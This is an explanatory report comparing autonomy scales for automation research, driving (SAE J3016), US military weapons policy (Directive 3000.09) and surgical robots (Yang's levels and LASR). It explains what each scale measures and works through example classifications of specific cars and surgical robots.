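# Autonomy scales for vehicles, medical devices and weapons: what each measures and whether moral judgment fits

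## What autonomy scales rank and where the three came from

An autonomy scale sorts machines by what they do without a person. Engineers, regulators and armed forces use these scales to decide who must watch the road while a car steers itself, how closely a surgeon must supervise a robot that sutures, and which weapons need approval from senior officials before anyone develops them. Driving has a standard, SAE J3016, which gives a car's driving features a level from 0 to 5. Medicine has several competing proposals. The US military has Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which puts weapons into named categories without numbering them. All of these build on several decades of research on how people and computers share work, and take much of their vocabulary from it.

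### Automation, autonomy and two ways of sorting

Automation is the older and simpler idea. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard *Automation* (2003) defines it as a device independently accomplishing a function that a person used to carry out. A garden sprinkler on a timer fits this definition because it does the job of a person with a hose. Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) traces definitions back to 1956 and reports that researchers long complained of having no standard one, because each definition depended on the system its author had in mind.

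Autonomy adds self-government. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, describes it as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. For example, a sprinkler might measure the soil each evening and calculate whether to run and for how long. Like the timer, it replaces the person with the hose, but it also sets the watering schedule, which the timer leaves to its owner. The designer still sets the limits on that schedule.

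Writers disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. The Defense Science Board counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which would include a timer. It traces the engineering use of the word to the fly-ball governor, whose spinning weights regulated the speed of steam engines. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 review, uses a stricter definition, under which a machine that only supplies information or suggestions and is not free to decide has no autonomy, however much work it saves. Buyers therefore learn little from the claim that a product is "autonomous" unless the seller defines the word.

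Schemes for sorting machines also differ in form. A ranked scale puts its classes in order, so that level 3 has more of some property than level 2. The step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, so the numbers are only ordered labels and don't justify calling a level 4 machine "twice as autonomous" as a level 2 machine. Categories separate things without ranking them, as blood groups A and B do.

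Classifying a machine on a ranked scale means finding how far up it belongs, and it is tempting to read a high level as a mark of quality. When a scale consists of categories, the classifier has to find which definition the machine meets, and may wrongly assume that the categories are ranked. This second mistake is easy to make with Directive 3000.09. Its definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A missile with advanced electronics can therefore be classed as semi-autonomous.

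### Ten levels, then four stages

Numbered scales for a computer's share of the work began with research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person could remotely control a vehicle equipped with sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied jobs on the seabed alone, so the practical option was to give the computer part of the task. The report defined ten levels to describe which part the computer would do.

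Suppose an operator is using a remote arm to unscrew a nut. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and the operator plans and makes every movement. At level 5 the computer proposes a way to grip and turn the nut, and goes ahead only if the operator approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the plan within a limited time. At level 10 it decides everything itself and ignores the operator.

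Most people now quote that wording, which comes from a 2000 paper. The 1978 original began differently. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), its lowest levels describe a person who does the whole job until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. Two writers who cite "level 1" may therefore mean slightly different things.

The levels in between vary in different things, though their numbering suggests a uniform scale. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the computer gives the person: a full set, a few, or one. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it always reports afterwards, reports when asked, or reports when its own program determines that it should. The arm is no more capable at level 9 than at level 7. The order is still defensible, because the person's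 control weakens as the levels rise. But the scale ranks the person's say and knowledge at least as much as the machine's ability.

The number of levels in a scale depends on what its users need to tell apart, and there is nothing natural about ten. Gawron describes a 1995 scheme by Endsley and Kiris with five levels, from no automation through decision support to full automation. She also notes that some aircraft operators recognise only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving it engaged with the flight management computer for hours. In 1987, Wiener used two continuous measures, one for how much the computer monitors and one for how much it controls.

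Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a more thorough fix in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a description of a machine needs four settings instead of one. They kept the ten levels as a scale for the selection of decisions and actions, so the gathering and analysis of information must be described separately.

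A single number leaves out the difference between two imaginary gardens. One has soil probes and a forecasting program, while the other has a program that controls the water valves.

| Stage | Garden with probes | Garden with valves |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Machine: probes measure the soil | Person: the gardener feels the soil |
| Analysing it | Machine: software estimates which beds will dry out | Person: the gardener judges how dry each bed is and types it in |
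| Deciding | Person: the gardener chooses which beds to water | Machine: the program chooses the beds and the amount |
| Acting | Person: the gardener carries the hose | Machine: the valves open and close |

Each machine takes over two of the four stages, so averaging the stages gives both gardens the same score. A score based on the decision alone puts the valves near the top and the probes at the bottom, and ignores everything the probes do. But if a probe breaks, the gardener gets a bad estimate and can still see that the bed is wet before watering it. If the gardener mistypes a figure, the valves flood the bed without anyone checking first. Whoever is responsible for safety needs the four separate settings, because a single number doesn't show at which stage a person could catch a mistake.

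Splitting the task does not fix another limitation of the ladder, which is that each step up leaves the person less to control. If the valves had a display of tonight's plan and a stop button, the gardener would control more while the machine did as much as before. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and recommends designs that score high on both. This is a sound criticism of the ladder, but the recommendation will be easier to follow in a garden than where events move faster than a person can read a display.

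In 2012 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to abandon autonomy levels, observing that one system can be at several levels at once. Sheridan himself had remarked in 2000 that people took the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. Driving and much of medicine still use numbered levels.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public argument about weapons mostly uses looser terms than the numbered levels. These terms describe a person's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses again. With a person *in* the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval, much as at level 5. With a person *on* the loop, the machine carries on unless the person watching interrupts it, much as at level 6. With the person *out* of the loop, the machine completes the cycle without waiting for anyone.

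The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapon systems, "on the loop" to those that an operator supervises and can halt, and "out of the loop" to autonomous ones. The directive treats operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems as one kind of autonomous weapon system, so the match is handy but wrongly suggests a ranking of three levels.

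The phrases are also misleading when nobody says which decision they refer to. Some guided missiles are "fire and forget" weapons, meaning that a person identifies the target and the missile then uses autonomous functions to reach it. The person is in the loop when the target is chosen but not during the flight. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous because its definitions depend on who chooses the target. Somebody more interested in what happens after launch could accurately describe the same missile as having no human in the loop.

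A person on the loop has the power to step in but may not be alert enough to use it, and aviation research gives some reason for doubt. Gawron reports that Endsley and Kiris measured the share of correct responses after automation failed, and that people who had been working manually did best while those who had been relying on full automation did worst. In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, 18 airline pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the task 21 percent of the time when the flight went to plan and 7 percent when it did not. The sample is small, the thoughts were self-reported, and the comparison is between quiet and eventful flights, so the figures do not carry over to any particular car or weapon. They do fit the ordinary experience that watching a machine work properly is dull. A scale that records only whether a person *may* intervene will put a system in the same class whether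 its supervisor is attentive or distracted.

### One standard, several proposals and one directive

In driving, one document dominates. SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, first issued J3016 in January 2014 and has revised it several times; the April 2021 edition is the usual reference. J3016 is a "recommended practice", so it is legally binding only where a legislature or regulator writes it into its own rules, as California has done in its regulations on autonomous vehicles. Eley, King and colleagues (2024) recount in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* that it began as an effort to give engineers common terms. Later editions added the human roles in driving automation, and then fleet operations and the remote centres that assist vehicles. Because both the scope and the wording have changed, a level quoted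 from an old press release may rest on an older text.

No official body maintains an autonomy scale for medicine. Researchers have published proposals in journals, but none binds manufacturers or hospitals. Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots in 2017. In 2024, Lee and colleagues published the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), which covers only surgical robots. Diagnostic software and implanted devices have no robotic arm to supervise and need different scales. The US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a device may go on sale, sorts devices into three classes by risk, so a company can bring a robot to market without stating its level of autonomy. Newer proposals do not replace older ones, and a medical level is meaningful only when its scale is named, because two reviewers using different scales can correctly give the same robot different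 levels.

Only the military document is binding, and only within the department that wrote it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board's report. The department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, last updated the directive in January 2023. The armed services must follow it when they develop and field weapons. Other governments do not have to, and the Congressional Research Service notes that international talks on these weapons still have no agreed definition. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, Congress requires only that the secretary inform the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. A 2026 order calls for another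 revision, so anyone who classifies a weapon should first check which text is in force.

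## Classifying a driving feature under SAE J3016

SAE J3016 classifies driving features by how they divide the work of driving between a person and a machine. It calls this work the dynamic driving task, which covers the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. Choosing a destination or departure time is not part of the task, so navigation software doesn't affect a feature's level.

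The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dated 20 September 2026. Its scope keeps the six levels and the main rules for applying them but replaces the short descriptions beside the numbers. Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed with continual supervision. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions. Most classifications use the April 2021 edition, and its clauses may have changed since.

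### Five questions

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists the elements that separate the levels. A person classifying driving features can turn these elements into five questions and ask them in order, one feature at a time.

1. Does the feature do part of the driving on a sustained basis? It has to keep working between events and through them, an event being anything on the road that calls for a response. If it does not, it is at Level 0.
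2. Does it handle steering, speed or both? One of the two makes it Level 1. Both at the same time make it at least Level 2.
3. Does it also do all the detecting and responding? If the driver must look out for hazards that the feature may miss, it goes no higher than Level 2.
4. Who performs the fallback, the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for? If a person has to be ready to do it, the feature is at Level 3.
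5. Is its operational design domain limited? This is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the maker designed the feature to work. A system that performs its own fallback is at Level 4 if the domain has limits and at Level 5 if it has none.

| Level and 2021 name | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
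| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
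| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE puts conventional cruise control at Level 0 because it does not meet the strict meaning of "sustained". It can hold a car at 60 miles an hour for hours, but it does not respond to a slower car ahead. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1, as is lane centring, which steers continuously to hold the car in its lane. SAE International's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), puts the two together at Level 2.

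The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature must detect the lane lines and the car ahead, but it cannot recognise everything, so the driver has to watch for what it misses. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb that people who are supposed to pay attention are still driving, even when a feature is helping with the steering and pedals.

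Whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel is a poor guide to a feature's SAE level. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), a reference note from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, labels Level 1 "hands on" and Level 2 "hands off", but in 2021 Level 2 included both General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Tesla's Autopilot, which checked that they kept them on it. A Level 2 driver need not be in the car. SAE International gives the example of a parking feature that moves the car while its owner stands outside, holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the car's path, the owner releases the button and the car stops. Because the owner is watching for hazards, they count as a remote driver and the feature is Level 2.

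A fallback may end with a person driving on, or with what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Some Level 3 systems can reach such a stop without help when circumstances allow. This does not make them Level 4, which requires a system that can always make the stop itself, as Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained to SAE International's magazine editors in 2021. A car may be able to pull onto the shoulder after a failure, but the failure may happen on a bridge that has no shoulder. Some cars will also halt in their lane if a Level 3 user ignores the alert. SAE treats that as a last resort built into the vehicle, and it does not raise the level either.

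A Level 5 ("full") system must handle every road and condition in its region of the world that a typically skilled driver could manage, but it may pull over and wait for a white-out snowstorm to pass. If the maker rules out night driving, however, the feature is at Level 4.

### The engaged feature and the maker's intent

A level describes the feature in use at a given moment. One of SAE's example vehicles has adaptive cruise control and lane centring, each at Level 1, and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. Its owner drives to the freeway at Level 0, may use cruise control for a few miles, and reaches Level 3 only when traffic thickens and the jam feature takes over. The label "Level 3 car" would therefore be inaccurate for most of the journey. If a vehicle is driven only by a machine in normal service, the feature and the vehicle effectively have the same level. SAE International's *Taxonomy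 and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) applies the rule about engaged features to vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

The level is also incomplete without the operational design domain, because "Level 4" covers both a feature that parks a car in one garage and a taxi service that spans a city. SAE calls the combination of level and domain a usage specification.

Makers assign a feature's level according to design intent, meaning what they designed the feature to do and what they expect of its user. The level does not depend on how well the feature or the user performs. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still responsible for taking over. A Level 5 feature that encounters one road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. A prototype designed for Level 4 is already Level 4 while a company tests it with an employee watching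 from the driver's seat. SAE International uses design intent because nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. For example, a hundred thousand uneventful miles would not show whether the feature or its user was responsible for dealing with an emergency.

Under this rule, two cars can drive down the same street in the same way, each with an attentive person at the wheel, and be at different levels. One is at Level 2 because its design depends on that person, and the other is at Level 4 because the person is there only for the test. A bystander cannot tell which is which. For a car on sale, the best evidence an outsider has is usually the owner's manual, since SAE derives the roles from the design and the instructions to the user. If the manual requires constant attention, the feature is at Level 2 or below. A prototype has no owner's manual, so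 outsiders have to rely on what the company tells them.

### Why emergency braking has no level of its own

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when it detects a likely collision. No person decides to brake at that moment, so it would rank near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. J3016 nevertheless excludes it from driving automation, and SAE's chart lists it at Level 0, along with blind spot and lane departure warnings.

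SAE International does not count emergency braking as driving automation because it is not "sustained". It intervenes for a moment, and the driver remains responsible for steering, controlling speed and watching the road. Adaptive cruise control, by contrast, takes over control of speed for as long as it is on. SAE International excludes anti-lock brakes, electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance for the same reason as emergency braking. People misclassify lane keeping assistance because it sounds like lane centring, so a classifier has to find out whether the feature steers continuously or only intervenes briefly when there is a hazard.

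Excluding emergency braking makes sense for a scale meant to tell people what their job is. If it counted toward a level, a driver who does everything could have the same level as a driver whose car controls its own speed. But the name "No Driving Automation" is misleading, and SAE itself acknowledges that these systems perform automated functions. A Level 0 car may brake hard without any human decision, so the level doesn't show whether a machine can act alone. At Levels 3 to 5, the same kind of braking does fall within the classification because the system is doing all the driving, which includes avoiding collisions.

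### Three cases

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed at the same time, which takes it past Level 1, but the driver must keep watching the road. Wendling classed it as Level 2 in 2021, and Kommersant still listed Tesla among the makers of Level 2 systems in January 2026, together with BMW and Ford. The driver gets no guaranteed takeover time and must react to a hazard, such as an object falling off a truck, with or without a warning. Limits on roads and speeds are part of the operational design domain and don't change this duty. A future Tesla feature that worked on any road at any speed but still needed a supervisor would be Level 2. Far more people will use this level than any above it. In China, the industry ministry put the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for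 autonomous driving system safety*.

A Level 2 design relies on an attentive driver, so makers add equipment to check for one. Tesla's early method sensed hand contact and force on the steering wheel. Some owners defeated it by hanging a weight on the wheel, and a few left the driver's seat. In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would also use a camera facing the driver. Autopilot was still a Level 2 system when the driver's seat was empty, and the owner was misusing it rather than operating a Level 4 system.

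Traffic-jam systems are the usual example of Level 3. In 2021, Honda became the first company to sell a car with a Level 3 system, and Kommersant dates Mercedes-Benz's system to 2023. SAE International describes a typical traffic-jam feature as doing all the driving in dense, slow traffic on freeways with fully controlled access. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. When the traffic clears, or a crash scene blocks the way, the system issues a request to intervene and continues driving for "at least several seconds" while the person takes over. J3016 sets no exact time and no top speed, so a classifier has to get both figures from the carmaker and should record them beside the level.

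Under the 2026 description of Level 3, the person using the feature must still respond to an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. A burst tyre or a broken suspension part may not trigger an alert, so the user must notice the problem from the car's behaviour. The system is responsible for handling sudden hazards in traffic. Wendling said that a Level 3 system must manage any situation too urgent for a handover, and that German law already required this.

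A driverless taxi has no such person on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began the first Level 4 taxi service in 2020, according to Kommersant. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that on 3 September 2026 one of Waymo's cars pulled itself over in San Francisco's Richmond District after detecting what the company described as a violation. SAE's definition of a fallback requires a system failure or a departure from the design conditions, so this stop does not qualify and does little to confirm that the car is Level 4. A relevant fallback would be closer to J3016's example of a taxi, limited to a city centre, that responds to a failure by switching on its hazard lights, parking at the roadside and summoning help.

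Nobody inside the taxi has to take over, so there is no takeover time to state. The limits to record are the service area and any restrictions on speed, weather or hours. These limits keep the taxi at Level 4 however well it drives. Extending the service to another city would enlarge its operational design domain without changing the level. As of early 2026, Kommersant found no system at Level 5.

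### Where classification goes wrong

Product names and everyday terms are the most common source of error, because they can suggest a higher level than the design supports. SAE International advises against "self-driving", which people use when a car has no driver, when nobody in it is driving, or when a machine does any part of the driving. It also rejects "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and users' commands rather than governing themselves. Company forecasts are also unreliable evidence of a feature's level. In 2021, The Robot Report noted that Tesla, whose cars were then at Level 2, had retreated from Elon Musk's claim that they would soon reach Level 5.

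Suppliers have also invented "Level 2+" for features they place between Levels 2 and 3. Wendling rejected the label: "There are no in-betweens!" Either the driver must watch the road or the system does all the watching, and a system that handles everything except its own mistakes still needs someone to watch for them. The 2021 edition likewise forbids "2.5" and "partial Level 4". Some Level 2 features can do much more than others, and suppliers could describe that difference by listing the manoeuvres and roads each feature handles. A buyer cannot learn any of this from the plus sign, which may also suggest that slightly less attention is acceptable.

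Remote staff make classification harder. In Wendling's example, a double-parked van blocks a driverless taxi's lane, and the taxi can get past only by crossing a double yellow line, so it signals a person at the operations centre. If that person sends instructions and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself, SAE calls this remote assistance, and the taxi is at Level 4. If the person steers and brakes using the taxi's cameras and a joystick, it is remote driving, and Wendling put the taxi at Level 3.

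Remote driving alone does not determine a vehicle's level, though. J3016 also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus and parks itself at the side of the road before a remote driver returns it to its yard. The vehicle reached a safe stop without help, so it remains Level 4. A classifier should therefore ask whether the design needs a remote person to drive or to perform the fallback during normal service. This is hard to judge from outside, because a taxi waiting for advice looks much like one waiting for a remote driver. Remote assistance is becoming a profession of its own, and in August 2026 AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published guidance on how to train and assess remote assistants for Level 4 and 5 vehicles.

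SAE International insists that the levels are nominal and don't rank features by merit, sophistication or order of arrival, though many people read them as a ladder of quality. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run on closed tracks for decades, are at Level 4, yet a Level 3 feature that works on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. This can happen because J3016 combines two separate things in one number, the division of work between driver and system and whether the operating conditions are limited. SAE concedes that it did this for simplicity.

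The levels are not purely nominal, because they rank how much of the driving the system takes on. In the table of levels, duties pass one after another from the driver to the system. The levels do not rank how well the system drives or how difficult its surroundings are. A buyer who chooses Level 3 over Level 2 gets permission to look away under stated conditions, but not necessarily a safer car. The 2026 edition states that J3016 "is not a safety standard".

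### Criticism of the levels and SAE's replies

Much of the criticism concerns who the levels are for. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) examined how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use them. They found that the levels reach the public through the media and influence car-buying decisions, although many people do not understand them as the standard intends. They also found that the standard omits topics its users need, but concluded that specialised terms make communication more efficient and that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise.

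Wendling replied to such complaints that J3016 is an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public", with a simplified chart for everyone else. The first part of that defence is weak, because the 2021 edition lists usefulness in law, media and public discourse among its guiding principles. Wendling acknowledged that the chart has a problem too. Her colleagues found no correct way to draw the detecting and responding part of the driving task, which determines whether a driver must keep watch. SAE has since moved closer to its critics' position. Its 2026 descriptions mention supervision at Levels 1 and 2 and state at every higher level whether a human may have to drive, information that the word "partial" did not convey.

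Wendling also argued that J3016 is a convention. She said it could have been different, but it is comprehensive and consistent, and without it people would lack the language even to argue about it. This is a fair answer to objections about where a particular line falls, but it is less persuasive when the objection is that a level gives a person a job that people do badly.

Level 3 is open to that objection because its user may stop watching the road but must be able to drive again within seconds. Gawron's evidence on how people respond when full automation fails is a reason for concern. SAE International distinguishes being receptive from monitoring, since someone can notice a fire alarm without having listened for it. The distinction is sound, but after noticing a request to take over, the user must still do the harder work of understanding what is happening on the road and acting correctly.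 J3016 requires the system to allow enough time for this but does not specify how much. A slow response would not change the level, because the level is based on the role that the design gives the user. Showing that people can perform that role requires testing the particular system with ordinary drivers.

Makers assign levels to their own features, and Wendling expected liability and competition to keep them honest. A company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk lawsuits, and its rivals would probably expose it. Those pressures discourage inflated claims, but they do much less to stop a company from calling a feature Level 2 in the manual, so that the driver remains responsible, while its advertising encourages the driver to relax. The Level 2 classification may be correct under J3016, so a classifier who checks only the level will miss the fault in the advertising.

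## Classifying a surgical robot

The best-known autonomy scale in medicine took its format from the scale for driving. *Medical robotics*, a 2017 editorial in Science Robotics by Yang, Cambias and colleagues, cited the driving scale, SAE J3016, and noted that medical robots had no comparable levels. It offered six as "one possible framework" for discussion, and researchers adopted them. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a July 2026 review, still uses them and reports that no robot has reached the highest level.

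### The six levels of Yang and colleagues

| Level and name | What the robot does | Examples from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | A remotely operated robot, including one that scales the surgeon's movements; a prosthesis that obeys its wearer |
| 1, Robot assistance | Guides or supports a person who keeps continuous control | A surgical robot with virtual fixtures, which are software limits on where an instrument can move; a leg device that helps with balance |
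| 2, Task autonomy | Performs a specific task that a person starts | Suturing along a line that the surgeon has indicated |
| 3, Conditional autonomy | Generates strategies, and a person selects one or approves the robot's choice | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts itself |
| 4, High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
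| 5, Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human | A "robotic surgeon" capable of everything a general surgeon does |

Between Levels 1 and 2 the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. At Level 1 the surgeon guides the instrument throughout. At Level 2 the surgeon gives an instruction, watches the robot carry it out and intervenes if necessary.

Yang and colleagues kept the numbering of the driving levels and much of the wording, including "conditional", "high" and "full", but not the criteria behind them. The J3016 levels depend on who watches the road and who performs the fallback, and Yang and colleagues' levels include neither criterion. A car at driving Level 4 needs no supervisor, whereas their Level 4 robot works under a doctor's supervision, so a reader who knows the driving levels will probably overestimate a Level 4 surgical robot. They also included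 no equivalent of the operational design domain, though they warned that Level 3 can mean very different things in a home-assistance robot and a surgical one. They described the variety of tasks, settings and risks in medicine as "practically limitless", in contrast to driving.

One of the Level 3 examples, a leg prosthesis, does not fit the level's definition. The definition says that a person selects or approves a strategy, but the wearer does neither. The leg adjusts without the wearer's direct attention. Someone classifying a device should therefore work from the definitions and use the examples only as illustrations.

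### How LASR separates making a plan from choosing it

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) adapted these levels to create LASR, which divides surgery into four functions: generating possible plans, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Three of these functions account for most of the differences between levels.

| LASR level | Generates the plan | Selects the plan | Executes the plan |
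|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2, Task autonomy | Surgeon, who supplies the necessary information | Surgeon | Robot, through preprogrammed actions |
| 3, Conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon, who may revise it | Robot |
| 4, High-level autonomy | Robot | Robot, subject to the surgeon's approval | Robot |
| 5, Full autonomy | Robot | Robot, without prior approval | Robot |

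Level 0 covers operations without any robotic equipment.

Monitoring is harder to use to separate the levels, because the robot monitors its own actions from Level 2 upwards and a surgeon may supervise at any level. Whoever classifies the robot has to find out how much it depends on the surgeon. A Level 4 robot may request help when its uncertainty becomes too great for safety, but it must be able to finish the procedure if nobody intervenes. A Level 5 robot must handle every complication without needing to request help.

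A reviewer working from clearance documents can apply the definitions in order. The reviewer first looks for any movement that the robot makes without the surgeon's continuous control. If there is none, the robot is at Level 1. Otherwise, the reviewer finds out where the plan comes from. A plan built from information that the surgeon enters points to Level 2, while one that software generates from the patient's scans points to Level 3 or above. The reviewer then checks whether the surgeon chooses among plans, approves the robot's choice or has no say before the robot starts.

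Lee and colleagues gave each surgical robot the level of its most autonomous capability, so a robot keeps its LASR level even if the surgeon never uses that capability. Under J3016, by contrast, a car's level changes as its owner switches features on and off.

### What the review of cleared robots found

Lee and colleagues searched three public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases of cleared devices in March and December 2023, mainly for decisions made since January 2015. They screened 37,981 records, read 6,445 reports and grouped 1,620 of these into 49 distinct robots. The grouping was necessary because a company files a new submission each time it makes certain changes to a device. To count as a surgical robot, a device needed a computer-controlled moving part that handles an instrument used inside the body. This rule excluded robots that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound,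 because they make no incision.

Of the 49 robots, 42 (86 percent) were at Level 1, four (8 percent) at Level 2 and three (6 percent) at Level 3. None reached Level 4 or 5. Lee and colleagues describe Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci as entirely under the surgeon's control, which is Level 1. The Level 3 robots were TSolution One, which mills bone in knee and hip surgery; the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which positions needles for prostate biopsies; and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. These three do narrow jobs, and two of them were first cleared in 2011.

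The list also shows that machine learning and autonomy are separate properties. TSolution One is at Level 3, though neither its FDA documents nor its marketing mentions machine learning. Cirq, a robot made by Brainlab, is at Level 1, though its FDA documents describe machine-learning features.

Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. The seven robots above Level 1 make that description questionable. Lee and colleagues argue that it no longer fits a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

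The paper's counts are more reliable for the large groups than for the small ones. One researcher screened the records and assessed the reports, and the paper does not measure how often a second rater would have assigned the same level. Only three robots were at Level 3, so classifying one differently would change that group by a third. The researcher also used manufacturers' websites, which do not always match the official documents. Three companies advertised machine-learning features that did not appear in their FDA summaries.

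Research prototypes from roughly the same period also had low levels of autonomy. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, by Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, reviewed 129 studies published between 2010 and May 2022, with two reviewers extracting the data independently. On the scale of Yang and colleagues, 97 of the studies described Level 1 applications, 30 Level 2 and two Level 3. Only four studies included tests on live animals, all of them pigs, and none involved a human patient.

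### A remotely operated robot

The surgeon controls a remotely operated robot such as the da Vinci with hand controls at a console, and the instruments follow. The surgeon makes and chooses the plan and commands every movement. The robot may filter out hand tremor, but it starts no action on its own. LASR lists remote operation as a form of "passive support", so the robot is at Level 1. Yang and colleagues put the same robot at Level 0 because its output is the movement the surgeon wanted. If the manufacturer added virtual fixtures, the robot would move up to Level 1 on their scale and stay at Level 1 on LASR.

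This difference explains some apparent contradictions in the literature. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, places most commercial systems at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues place most of them at Level 1. The two sources agree about the robots but use scales with different starting points.

A doctor's distance from the patient does not affect the robot's autonomy level. Doctors control the CorPath GRX, a robot for heart and blood-vessel procedures, with a joystick and touch screen at a remote workspace. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2 because it also has a set of automated movements.

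### A bone-cutting robot

TSolution One's planning software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy, which puts the robot above LASR Level 2. The surgeon can revise the plan and must approve it, which keeps the robot below Level 4. The robot then prepares the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. TSolution One is therefore at LASR Level 3, and it is also at Level 3 on the scale of Yang and colleagues.

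A small change in the planning stage would put the robot at Level 2 on both scales. The surgeon would specify every cut and the robot would only carry them out, although the milling would look the same to an observer in the operating room. Think Surgical makes both TSolution One and the TMINI, a handheld tool that follows a surgical plan based on a CT scan and compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. Lee and colleagues put the TMINI at Level 2.

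The Level 3 rating for TSolution One is open to challenge. Under LASR, a Level 3 robot can propose various strategies and updates them by constantly monitoring the surgical environment. The review's summary of TSolution One mentions one tailored plan but no updating during surgery. A strict rater could therefore choose Level 2, and anyone classifying the robot should ask the manufacturer whether the plan can change once cutting has begun.

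### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder system

A research system from Johns Hopkins University is harder to classify. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained software to control a da Vinci robot during part of a gallbladder removal, in which the robot had to clip and cut two tubes. According to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the training data included about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. The people recording them sometimes deliberately created a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover.

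The system has two parts. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, a planner analyses recent images from the camera inside the surgical field every three seconds and writes an instruction in ordinary language. The instruction either names the next step or describes a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The second part turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. In one trial the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once, and the planner corrected it so that it clipped only one.

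Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, and it completed all 17 steps on each. With so small a sample, a system that failed 31 percent of the time would still succeed on all eight about one time in 20. The organs came from pigs and were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or with tissue that moves during breathing. In a preliminary comparison, the system moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41 percent longer. Neither clipped or cut any tissue in that comparison, because the team had modified the instruments so that both could work on the same tissue.

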